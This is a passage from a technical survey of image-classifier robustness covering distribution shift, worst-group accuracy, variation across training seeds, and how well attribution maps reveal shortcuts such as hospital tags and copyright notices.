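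A drop in accuracy is a net figure. If a corruption lowers a classifier's accuracy by two percentage points, it may have made 2 per cent of the answers wrong, or made 10 per cent wrong and corrected 8 per cent. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, therefore paired the clean and corrupted results for each image. They also tested whether artificial corruptions predict real failures, using 44 classifiers and images rephotographed from a screen or a print. For each classifier, they ranked the images by the average probability it gave the correct label over 18 corrupted copies. Under mild conditions, the lowest-ranked 20 per cent of images contained 67 per cent of the failures on screen and 45 per cent of those in print. Ranking by confidence on the clean image found 58 and 36 per cent, so the corruptions added a modest amount of useful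 information. Under the harshest print conditions, the corruption-based ranking was barely better than chance.

Testers can also measure stability without labels, by checking how far an image's embedding moves when the image is edited. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six encoders, which are networks that turn images into embeddings for other programs to use. They edited each image at several strengths and computed the radius of the smallest ball containing all the resulting embeddings. The embeddings often spread widely, and average accuracy fell roughly linearly as the spread grew. Some of the worst edits were ordinary, such as a frosted-glass blur that cut one ImageNet classifier's accuracy by 9.4 per cent.

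### New places and new instruments

Artificial corruptions are easy to produce, but a new hospital may differ from the old ones in its patients, stains and scanners all at once. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten data sets in which such differences arise naturally. Each input belongs to a domain $d$, such as a hospital, a camera or a region, with its own distribution $P_d$. The training data are a mixture

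$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d,$$

and the test data are a mixture with other weights. If the test domains have zero weight in training, the test is of domain generalisation, meaning performance in places the network has never seen. If the domains are the same and only their proportions change, it is a test of subpopulation shift.

A tumour detector trained on tissue slides from some hospitals was 93.2 per cent accurate on new slides from those hospitals and 70.3 per cent accurate on slides from another hospital. A classifier that identifies animal species in photographs from automatic cameras scored 47.0 on photographs from the cameras used in training and 31.0 on photographs from other cameras, using a measure that weights all species equally.

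Part of such a gap may arise because the new place is harder. Wheat heads, for example, are difficult to pick out where the crop grows densely, whatever the training data. Koh and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the test images fixed and compare a network trained without the new domains with one trained on some images from them. For wheat heads, the first network scored 49.6 and the second 63.3, so unfamiliarity does lower performance. They had too little data to make this comparison for every data set. They also chose the ten data sets because performance dropped on them, and they list others, including one of driving scenes from different locations, where it did not drop appreciably. The figures therefore show how harmful a natural change can be, but are of little use for estimating how often one is harmful.

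Researchers have studied hospital differences most closely in pathology, where developers build classifiers on large encoders trained on tissue slides. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) found that the embeddings of all ten encoders they tested strongly reflected which hospital a slide came from. A program could predict the hospital from the embedding more accurately than it could predict the cancer type. When a classifier got the cancer type wrong, it was often because the slide resembled slides of other cancers from the same hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a later test of 20 encoders by Kömen and colleagues, in which no encoder was fully robust and corrections for staining and hospital did not remove the drop in performance.

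Larger size alone does not seem to make encoders robust. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, compared twelve pathology encoders and found that medium-sized ones were at least as resilient as larger ones. Accuracy fell and varied more when the test slides were less similar to the training slides. Further training aimed at robustness has been more successful. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that every encoder tested improved on an index of how strongly its embeddings reflect biology relative to the hospital the slide came from. Most ended near 0.9, where 1 would be full robustness, and accuracy hardly changed. But this training targets stains and scanners, which researchers already knew were a problem.

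### Traces of the camera

Encoders for ordinary photographs have a similar weakness. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier for each of 47 encoders to predict, from the embedding alone, how a photograph was taken or processed. For encoders trained to match images with captions, such as CLIP, the classifier could distinguish six levels of JPEG compression with over 80 per cent accuracy, although many of the differences are invisible to people.

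Camera prediction is harder to test fairly, because people photograph different things with different cameras. Ramos and colleagues covered 95 per cent of each image so that its subject would provide few clues. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11 per cent of the time. Accuracy was above 20 per cent with every caption-trained encoder and above 30 per cent with some.

A trace can be present in the embedding without affecting the label. Ramos and colleagues tested for an effect by giving each test image the label most common among its nearest neighbours in the training set. Accuracy tended to rise when the training images with the correct label shared the test image's processing, and to fall when the images with wrong labels shared it instead. Such a perfect match between label and processing is artificial, but weaker matches occur in real collections. For instance,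 photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, argue that such matches are the cause. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and varied the share of its images that received that setting instead of a random one. As this share rose, the trained network's labels depended more on compression. The make of camera also became easier to identify from the network, although nobody had linked it to the labels, so training had apparently made the network more sensitive to fine pixel patterns in general. Blurring, recolouring and greying images during training greatly reduced the effect. The camera is thus a shortcut like the hospital tag, except that people cannot see it in the image.

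### The worst group

Suppose that a classifier is right on 97 per cent of the inputs in a group that makes up 95 per cent of the data, and on 40 per cent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.95\times 0.97+0.05\times 0.40=0.9415,$$

or about 94 per cent. That looks respectable, yet the small group produces more than half of all the errors. Worst-group accuracy reports the lowest figure instead:

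$$\min_{g}\,P\big(f(x)=y\mid x\in g\big),$$

which here is 40 per cent. In *WILDS*, a classifier of toxic comments was 92.2 per cent accurate on average and 56.0 per cent accurate for the worst demographic group.

Small groups make this measure noisy. A test set of 1,000 inputs contains about 50 from the small group above, so the 40 per cent figure has a standard error of about 7 points. Taking the minimum across groups also biases the result downwards. If 16 groups of 50 inputs all had a true accuracy of 90 per cent, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be around 82 per cent. A tester should therefore report the size of each group and check a bad result on fresh data.

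Developers who have group labels can use Group DRO, which minimises the largest group loss rather than the average loss. It raised the comment classifier's worst-group accuracy from 56.0 to 70.0 per cent. But it did not help the tumour detector, which scored 68.4 per cent at the new hospital with Group DRO and 70.3 per cent without it.

### Equal scores, different networks

Across several training runs, the comment classifier's average accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, but its worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.6 points. D'Amour and colleagues studied this kind of variation in a 2020 paper. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed. They also repeated the final stage of training 30 times for BiT, a larger network that had already been trained on 300 million images. They tested all the copies on ImageNet-C at the highest severity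 and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unfamiliar settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
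| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

A copy's ordinary score was little or no guide to its score on the corrupted images. The spread in scores between copies depends heavily on the test. The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied far more on pixelated images than on ObjectNet.

Similar variation appeared in other fields. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. The evidence was weaker for ten copies of a skin-disease classifier, where the variation looked larger than chance would explain for only one of the four skin types analysed. In a language task, 100 networks had to decide which person a pronoun referred to. All were between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent accurate, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do.

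D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a fault that the data cause in every trained copy of a network. If doctors have drawn ink around the suspicious moles in the training photographs, relying on the ink gives the best possible test score, and any well-trained network will probably do so. With underspecification, a network that relies on the right features would score just as well, but nothing in the training procedure favors it. Training for longer does not fix this either. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports similar variation between runs after anywhere from 50 to 2,000 passes over CIFAR-10.

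The spread can be much larger for proofs of stability. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8 per cent in certified robustness over ten seeds, and a gap of 83 per cent between the best and the worst. A developer can therefore infer little about the certified robustness of one training run from that of another.

### Counting disagreements

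Two runs can have the same accuracy on a test and still make different mistakes. Their disagreement is the share of inputs to which they give different labels,

$$D(f,g)=P\big(f(x)\neq g(x)\big).$$

If both classifiers are 92 per cent accurate, each is wrong on 8 per cent of inputs. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate $D$ is at most $8+8=16$ per cent. It reaches 16 per cent if they never err on the same input, and 0 if they make exactly the same mistakes. If a hospital replaced one with the other, accuracy would not change, but up to 16 per cent of patients would get a different answer.

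Pairs of ResNet-50 networks trained by D'Amour and colleagues disagreed on 16.0 per cent of ordinary ImageNet images. They disagreed on 50.9 per cent of ObjectNet images, compared with 24.5 per cent of ImageNet images from the same classes. Some of that rise is expected, because the networks misclassify most ObjectNet images and two wrong answers can differ. The disagreement rate also does not reflect how confident the networks are, so *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) compares their outputs before they are turned into labels.

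*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) argues that most of the variation in test scores between runs is luck with a finite test set, and that the runs would score almost the same on unlimited data of the same kind. The ResNet-50 figures fit this. If chance decided independently, for each image, whether a run got it right, then 16 per cent disagreement on 50,000 images would give accuracy a standard deviation of at most 0.13 points, and the observed value was 0.11. For the pixelated images, the same assumption gives at most 0.22 points, less than a tenth of the 2.4 observed, so independent chance cannot explain the variation there. Choosing the seed with the best score on ordinary images therefore mostly selects for luck, but the runs do differ in how well they classify pixelated images.

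### Whether one kind of stability predicts another

Different kinds of stability need separate tests. *Beyond Accuracy* ranked 326 networks separately by how much accuracy they kept under corruption, under attack, and on images in other styles, such as sketches and silhouettes. Most of the qualities it measured tended to improve together, but the ranking for attacks had no statistically significant correlation with either of the other two. A network that resists worst-case perturbations may therefore be no better than others at classifying foggy images.

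An earlier study of 39 networks, *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), found one common factor across its robustness tests after controlling for ordinary accuracy. Large exceptions are still possible. In *Beyond Accuracy*, networks trained on images and captions kept on average all of their accuracy on images in other styles but only 60 per cent of it on corrupted images. Koh and colleagues cite a training method that improved robustness on a standard set of photographs but consistently reduced it on satellite images. A good score on ImageNet-C suggests somewhat better performance elsewhere, but it cannot replace a test at the hospital in question.

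### What the tester has to name

Testing a network on changed data requires someone to choose the corruptions, collect the slides from the new hospital or record which group each input belongs to, so the tests cover only changes that someone already suspected mattered, such as JPEG compression. Group DRO, which trains for the worst-performing group, has the same limitation. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) proved in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that any population of two or more groups includes at least one for which, if it is left out of Group DRO, one of two things is true. Either ordinary training already does as well as possible for the worst of the remaining groups, or Group DRO can produce a network that does worse on the omitted group than the ordinary one does. The theorem does not show that every omitted group suffers.

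Their own method needs no group labels for training. It gives more weight to examples where the network assigns a low probability to the correct label, and it raised worst-group accuracy on intensive-care records from 72.1 to 78.2 per cent. They still needed group labels to measure the improvement. Error-grouping methods are designed to find the groups without those labels.

Disagreement between runs comes closest to a test that needs no such knowledge, because it requires neither labels nor groups. When two runs classify the same input differently, at least one is wrong. However, this reveals a fault only if some runs have it and others do not. If every run relies on the hospital tag, they will all make the same errors, and training more runs will not reveal the fault.

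## Attribution maps as a way to find shortcuts

An attribution map is meant to reveal a shortcut, such as the hospital tag, from a single network, with no need to compare training runs. Software displays the map's scores as a heatmap over the image, so if the network relies on the tag, the tag should appear as a bright patch. This works only if the scores reflect what the network relies on and someone looks at the right images and recognises the problem.

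### How a map is computed

Let $F_k(x)$ be the network's score for label $k$ on image $x$. The simplest map is the input gradient. The computer runs the image through the network and then works backwards from $F_k$ to the pixels, just as it does when it searches for an adversarial example. Pixel $p$ gets the score

$$M_p(x)=\left|\frac{\partial F_k(x)}{\partial x_p}\right|.$$

The gradient at a pixel is how fast the label's score would change if the pixel changed slightly, which can differ greatly from how much the pixel contributed to the score. Suppose a network's arthritis score depends only on the brightness $t$ of the tag and equals $\min(5t,1)$. At $t=0.8$ the score is at its maximum, so the gradient is zero and the map is black, even though the tag alone determines the score. Gradients are also noisy. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradients of many copies of the image,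 each with random noise added.

Integrated gradients solves the problem of a score that has levelled off. It starts from a baseline image $\bar x$, usually all black, and follows the gradient as the real image fades in:

$$M_p(x)=(x_p-\bar x_p)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F_k\big(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\big)}{\partial x_p}\,d\alpha .$$

In practice, a program takes a few dozen steps from $\bar x$ to $x$, computes the gradient at each, and multiplies the average gradient for each pixel by that pixel's difference from the baseline. In the example, the gradient is 5 for the first quarter of the path and 0 for the rest, so it averages 1.25. The tag's score is $0.8\times1.25=1$, which is the whole output. In general, the scores of all the pixels add up to $F_k(x)-F_k(\bar x)$, because integrating a rate of change along a path gives the total change. A black baseline makes $x_p-\bar x_p$ zero for every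 black pixel, so the map can never show that a network relies on a black mark.

LIME needs only the network's outputs, not its weights. A program divides the image into $d$ patches, makes many copies in which it has greyed out a random selection of them, and records the network's score for each copy. Write $z_j=1$ if patch $j$ is visible in a copy and $z_j=0$ if it is hidden, and call the copy $x_z$. LIME then fits a simple linear model to the scores by choosing the weights $w$ that minimise

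$$\sum_z\pi(z)\Big(F_k(x_z)-w_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_jz_j\Big)^2,$$

where $\pi(z)$ gives more importance to copies that are closer to the original. Most versions also limit how many weights can differ from zero. The weight $w_j$ is the score of patch $j$. If the network outputs 0.9 whenever the tag is visible and 0.2 whenever it is hidden, the tag's patch gets a weight of 0.7 and every other patch gets 0. LIME is less suited to a shortcut like background blur, which is not confined to any one patch.

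### Searching through many maps

An auditor can study a few dozen maps, but not ten thousand. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, therefore had a computer sort the maps into groups, so that a person need only look at a few from each. They named the method spectral relevance analysis. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really reading its questioner's body language.)

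Their maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, and neuron $i$ in the layer before contributed $z_{ij}$ to its activation, then

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j .$$

For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

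The program computes a map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size and measures the similarity of each pair. It stores the similarities in a matrix $W$ and computes $L=D-W$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ holds each map's total similarity to the others. If the maps fell into $c$ groups with no similarity between groups, exactly $c$ eigenvalues of $L$ would be zero. Real groups overlap a little, so the first $c$ eigenvalues are small, and a jump after them (the eigengap) indicates the number of groups. Because the program clusters maps rather than photographs, two quite different scenes can end up together if the classifier relied on the same part of both.

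### The horse tag and the aeroplane sky

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network, trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL photographs. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises the small edge patterns in an image and applies a linear rule to the summary. They scored both by average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks photographs that contain an object above those that don't. The deep network scored much higher over all 20 classes (72.1 against 60.0 out of 100), but the two were nearly equal on horses (81.6 and 80.5).

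In the deep network's map, the relevance lay on the horse and its rider, while in the Fisher vector classifier's map, much of it lay on a photographer's copyright notice in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a notice at the bottom, and researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without spotting the pattern.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the notice from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added the notice to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". These edits are better evidence than the maps because they show directly that the notice changes the label. The maps also led to a more ordinary blind spot in the same classifier, which recognised boats mainly by the water below them and labelled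 a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

Clustering the horse maps gave four groups. One contained horses with riders, another contained hurdles and other riding scenery, and the other two contained the notice, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. But the researchers had already found the notice by looking at individual maps, so this shows only that clustering can recover a known shortcut. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with new software in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*. The bird maps formed one fairly uniform cloud, while the horse maps had several small outlying clusters, each with a slightly different version of the notice.

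The deep network had a shortcut that nobody had suspected. It accepts only square images, so the researchers' program padded the shorter side of each photograph by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane photographs, the added strips were mostly plain blue sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through maps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing anything wrong with these strips. The eigenvalues for "aeroplane" then showed large gaps, and in one of the groups the relevance lay on the strips. Changing how the program padded the images strongly affected the network's output. The attribution maps revealed this shortcut only after a computer had sorted them.

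Clustering attribution maps works best when a shortcut appears in only some images of a class. If the same notice had appeared in the same corner of every horse photograph, the maps would all have looked alike, with no outlying group to inspect.

Anders and colleagues also tested the method with a planted shortcut. They trained small networks to distinguish ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with five training runs per pair, and put a 2-by-2-pixel grey square in the corner of half the training images of one class in each pair. When the square appeared on the other class instead, the networks' accuracy fell below that of cleanly trained networks, which showed that all of them had learned to use it. Their clusters of maps should therefore have been more clearly separated than those of the clean networks. The separation was considerably greater for some pairs, but not consistently. Even where the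 difference was large, the researchers saw it by comparing each network with a clean one, which an auditor would not normally have.

### Experiments with planted shortcuts

Researchers can't tell from published discoveries how often maps fail, so they plant shortcuts to measure it. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network on pictures of birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto a bamboo forest. The network could tell the two backgrounds apart with 97 per cent accuracy when there was no animal in the picture. Most of the 15 attribution methods they tried highlighted the background.

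They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers, and to rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each one. With input gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Some participants recommended the faulty network even though its maps highlighted the wrong part of the image. Across all the faults in the study, people judged the networks mainly by whether the predicted labels were right. This makes shortcuts easy to miss, because a network that uses one gives the right label as long as the shortcut is present.

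The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues is a harder test, because it includes auditors who do not know what the shortcut is. The networks estimated a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand, graded arthritis in X-rays of the knee, or identified ten breeds of dog. The researchers planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network had learned to rely on the signal, they calculated a spurious score. If $s(x)$ is image $x$ with the signal added and $j$ is the label that goes with the signal, the score is

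$$P\big(f(s(x))=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\big).$$

To compute the score for a class $j$, they took images that lacked the signal and that the network did not label $j$, added the signal, and measured the fraction that switched to $j$. They called a network faulty if the score was above 0.85, and sound if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. They trained five networks of each kind from different seeds.

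They compared maps with an index of visual similarity. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. Two unrelated images usually score far below 0.1. They used the index in four comparisons:

- **Known signal:** a faulty network's map of an image with the signal, compared with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
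- **Unknown signal:** maps from a faulty and a sound network for the same image without the signal. A high value means that an auditor who has no images with the signal would see nothing unusual.
- **False alarm:** maps from a faulty and a sound network for the same image with the signal. A high value means that the sound network may look faulty too.
- **False alarm against the ideal:** a sound network's map of an image with the signal, compared with the ideal map for a faulty one. A high value is again bad.

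The table gives the results for the tag, except in the last column, which gives the known-signal result for the blur. Each cell lists the values for hands, knees and dogs, in that order. Guided backpropagation is a version of the input gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass.

| Method | Known tag | Unknown tag | False alarm | False alarm against the ideal | Known blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
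| Input gradient | 0.65, 0.51, 0.71 | 0.37, 0.32, 0.42 | 0.51, 0.46, 0.59 | 0.56, 0.42, 0.76 | 0.21, 0.13, 0.29 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.49, 0.76 | 0.39, 0.33, 0.41 | 0.55, 0.47, 0.64 | 0.53, 0.48, 0.73 | 0.20, 0.18, 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67, 0.47, 0.79 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.39 | 0.53, 0.45, 0.68 | 0.46, 0.41, 0.77 | 0.19, 0.17, 0.31 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81, 0.76, 0.88 | 0.75, 0.66, 0.64 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.81 | 0.13, 0.31, 0.35 |

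When the image contained the tag, the faulty networks' maps did highlight it, at least moderately well. They did much worse with the blur.

The false alarms weaken even the positive result. For dogs, similarity to the ideal map for a faulty network was 0.73 to 0.81 for the sound networks' maps and 0.71 to 0.88 for the faulty networks' maps. With input gradients, the sound networks came slightly closer to the ideal than the faulty ones. The index may exaggerate the similarity, because two mostly black maps look alike wherever their bright spots are. Still, a bright tag in a map of a dog photograph was poor evidence that the network relied on the tag. An auditor who already suspects the tag can do better without a map, by pasting the tag onto other images and measuring the fraction of labels that change. This fraction, the spurious score, was above 0.85 for every faulty network and below 0.1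 for every sound one.

Adebayo and colleagues also tried concept tests. The results differed significantly between faulty and sound networks when the concept was "tag" or "stripe", but not when it was "blur". When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would look at, such as the finger joints and the wrist, no signal produced a significant difference. An auditor who did not think to test the tag would therefore have missed it. Concept tests did cause fewer false alarms than attribution maps.

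An auditor can avoid having to name a concept by using a program that cuts the images into segments and tests each segment as a concept. In tests, one such program isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. A third type of tool lists the training images that most influenced an output. For an X-ray with the tag, a faulty network's list contained more tagged images, but the auditor would have had to pick a tagged X-ray to see this.

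### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told only some participants which signals a network might be relying on. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, concept tests, influential training images or only the network's predictions, and gave ratings on the same five-point scale as in the 2020 study. The table gives the median ratings.

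| What participants saw | Sound, not told | Sound, told | Faulty, not told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

None of the tools led the uninformed participants to reject the faulty network conclusively. Among the informed participants, only those who saw concept tests rejected it. Knowing about the tag did not make the maps more useful; the median rating stayed at 3.

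The tools may have had some effect on people who did not know about the signal. Their median rating of the faulty network was 3 with any of the three tools and 4 with predictions alone, differences that Adebayo and colleagues mark as statistically significant. But the influential images lowered the rating of the sound network just as much, so they may only have made people more cautious. A one-point difference is also hard to interpret because informed participants who saw only predictions rated the faulty network above the sound one. At best, SmoothGrad maps and concept tests moved people from recommending the faulty network to being undecided, which would not have stopped a hospital from using it.

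### Whether the maps contain a hidden warning

The unknown-signal comparison does not clearly support Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that the maps do not reveal a shortcut the auditor doesn't know about. For three of the four methods, the similarity between maps from faulty and sound networks was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or barely above weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ even on images without the tag. Guided backpropagation is the exception, with values of 0.64 to 0.75, and its maps are known to depend very little on the network's upper layers.

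A difference between the maps is a warning only if the fault caused it. Two sound networks trained from different seeds might also produce maps with a similarity of 0.35, and then we could learn nothing about the tag from that figure. The study's tables do not compare two such networks.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* gives another reason to distrust the index. It describes a test with artificial maps, some of them perfect explanations and some pure noise. In the unknown-signal comparison, the perfect maps scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996, so the index hardly distinguished between them. The paper therefore proposes measuring how well a second program, the detector, can tell from a map whether the network behind it is faulty. If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of maps from sound and faulty networks, the lowest average loss that any detector can achieve, in bits, is

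$$1-D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Real detectors do not reach this limit, so the paper instead reports their accuracy, for which guessing gives 50 per cent.

The experiments used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, one flat and one three-dimensional. The planted signals were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image. For each signal, the researchers trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks, then trained the detector on maps from 70 of each and tested it on maps from the other 30. With integrated gradients, the detector was 72 to 83 per cent accurate on the flat shapes and 99 to 100 per cent accurate on the three-dimensional ones. On the three-dimensional shapes, it was at least 98 per cent accurate even for images that lacked the signal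 and belonged to classes the signal had never accompanied. A person would see nothing suspicious in those maps. By the older index, maps from faulty and sound networks in this collection had a similarity of 0.81 to 0.85, which counts as high, so the detector can find signs of a shortcut even when the maps are very similar.

These results do not show that an auditor could use this hidden information. The detector was trained on 70 networks with exactly the same fault, whereas a human viewer did not know the shortcut. To build such a detector, an auditor with one arthritis network would already have to know the shortcut and train many networks with it. The detector may also have picked up some other effect of training on altered images, rather than the networks' reliance on the signal. A more relevant experiment would be to train a detector on networks that rely on squares and stripes and test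 it on networks that rely on noise.

The auditor might instead train a comparison network on X-rays from another hospital. Its attribution maps would probably differ from the original network's, but differences in patients or scanners could be the cause. Someone would still have to work out which differences between the maps involved the tag. This is easier if the X-rays under inspection carry the tag, but in that case clustering the original network's maps might have found it without a second network.

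### Maps for vision transformers

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers. A common design cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. An additional class token collects information from the others, and the network's final step computes the label from it. Patch decoding, a quick way to get a map, applies this final step to every patch token as if it were the class token. In an image of an elephant, one would expect the patches that show the elephant to score highest for "elephant". Patch decoding does not measure what a patch contributed to the output, so it is not strictly attribution, but auditors can easily mistake its maps for attribution maps.

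Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, measured how often the object's patches scored higher on average than the background. For 19 of 25 classifiers, the object scored higher in more than two-thirds of the images, and often in about 98 per cent. For four others, it scored higher in only 1.4 to 14.4 per cent, although almost all the classifiers were more than 88 per cent accurate. For CLIP and other caption-trained networks, the figure was never above 22.5 per cent. An auditor who saw maps with higher scores on the background might conclude that the network recognises elephants by the grass around them.

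An inverted map, which highlights the background instead of the object, is not in itself evidence of a shortcut. Schaffer and colleagues proved that for one simple task, a small transformer can carry out the best possible classification rule with infinitely many different weight settings. The decoded map highlights the object with some of these settings and the background with others.

Removing a patch and observing the output is more direct. With most networks, a tester has to cover the patch with something, and the network may react to the cover. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, give examples in which ResNet-50 mistook a partly masked corgi for a doormat and a partly masked songbird for a crossword puzzle. LIME has the same weakness, because it greys out patches. A vision transformer can process any number of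 tokens, so a tester can simply leave one out. If $\hat y$ is the network's confidence in the correct label and $\hat y_{-k}$ is its confidence without token $k$, the influence of that token is

$$\Delta_k=\hat y-\hat y_{-k}.$$

Kang and colleagues compare the influence of tokens inside and outside a box that people have drawn around the object. Their preferred index is

$$\text{M-TSI}=\frac{\max_{k\ \text{outside}}\Delta_k}{\max_{k\ \text{inside}}\Delta_k}.$$

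One index divides the highest patch influence outside the object's bounding box by the highest inside it. If the index is above 1, the most influential patch lies outside the box. A second index uses averages instead of maxima. It is similar to a ratio that Lapuschkin and colleagues used to show that the Fisher vector classifier relied on backgrounds.

They applied this to three networks with the same design but different training. On 26,317 ImageNet photographs that all three classified correctly, the index averaged 0.64 for the network trained on labels in the usual way and 0.68 for one first trained to fill in missing parts of images. It averaged only 0.35 for a network first trained with DINO, a method that uses no labels and trains one copy of a network to match another. The training method strongly affected how much the networks relied on the surroundings. The index also revealed photographs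 in which the most influential patches lay on a watermark, the same kind of shortcut as the copyright notice on the horses.

Many high scores had other causes. Kang and colleagues looked through several hundred high-scoring images and found boxes that covered only a few plants in a field of rapeseed, and balls so small that the network had to rely on the players. For the network trained on labels, "space bar" had the highest average score of any class among correctly classified photographs, at 4.99. But its photographs look almost the same as those for "typewriter keyboard", and the box covers only one key. An auditor would need someone to draw the boxes, and would then have to look at each case to decide whether it was a shortcut.

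Removing one token at a time can also miss a shortcut. If a hospital tag covers two patches and the network can recognise it from either one, removing just one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. This is another form of the input gradient's levelling-off problem. Kang and colleagues report that removing the 10 most influential tokens lowered the usual network's confidence by 0.14, compared with 0.08 for the tokens chosen by Grad-CAM, a popular attribution method. This comparison favours their method because they define influence as a loss of confidence.

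They also trained networks to classify breast masses in mammograms and found that in some images, influential patches lay outside the breast tissue, for example on fat in the chest. They have not tested the index on networks with a known shortcut, so nobody knows how often an auditor who followed up a high score would find a real shortcut.

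## Whether the explanations themselves are stable

An attribution map may highlight the hospital tag in one X-ray but not in another that looks identical and gets the same diagnosis. An auditor then cannot tell from the maps alone whether the network relies on the tag. Researchers therefore test the stability of maps much as they test the stability of labels. They have found that some maps change greatly even though the label stays the same, and that others hardly change even when someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers.

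### Measuring how far a map moves

Let $M(x)$ be the map for image $x$. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure its stability by the largest ratio between the change in the map and the change in the image, over all images within a distance $\varepsilon$:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}\frac{\lVert M(x')-M(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2}.$$

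This is a Lipschitz ratio like the one for a classifier's layers, but it is computed for the map and only near one image. They estimated it with a search program that could compute up to 200 maps per image, or 40 for slow methods such as LIME. On handwritten digits, small changes significantly affected every method they tried, and LIME most of all. They also slightly altered a photograph of a bull mastiff. A ResNet's confidence only fell from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the input-gradient map looked completely different.

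No particular value of the ratio counts as good, so it is only useful for comparing methods. For example, suppose a network's score is the larger of two pixel values. At (0.51, 0.50) the input gradient is (1, 0), because only the first pixel affects the score, and at (0.50, 0.51) it is (0, 1). The score is 0.51 at both points, but the map changes by $\sqrt2$ while the image changes by $0.01\sqrt2$, so the ratio is 100. With pixel values of 0.501 and 0.500 the ratio would be 1,000, and it grows without limit as the two values get closer. Any network that replaces negative numbers with zero can have such jumps, so the measured ratio for input gradients partly depends on how thoroughly the program searches.

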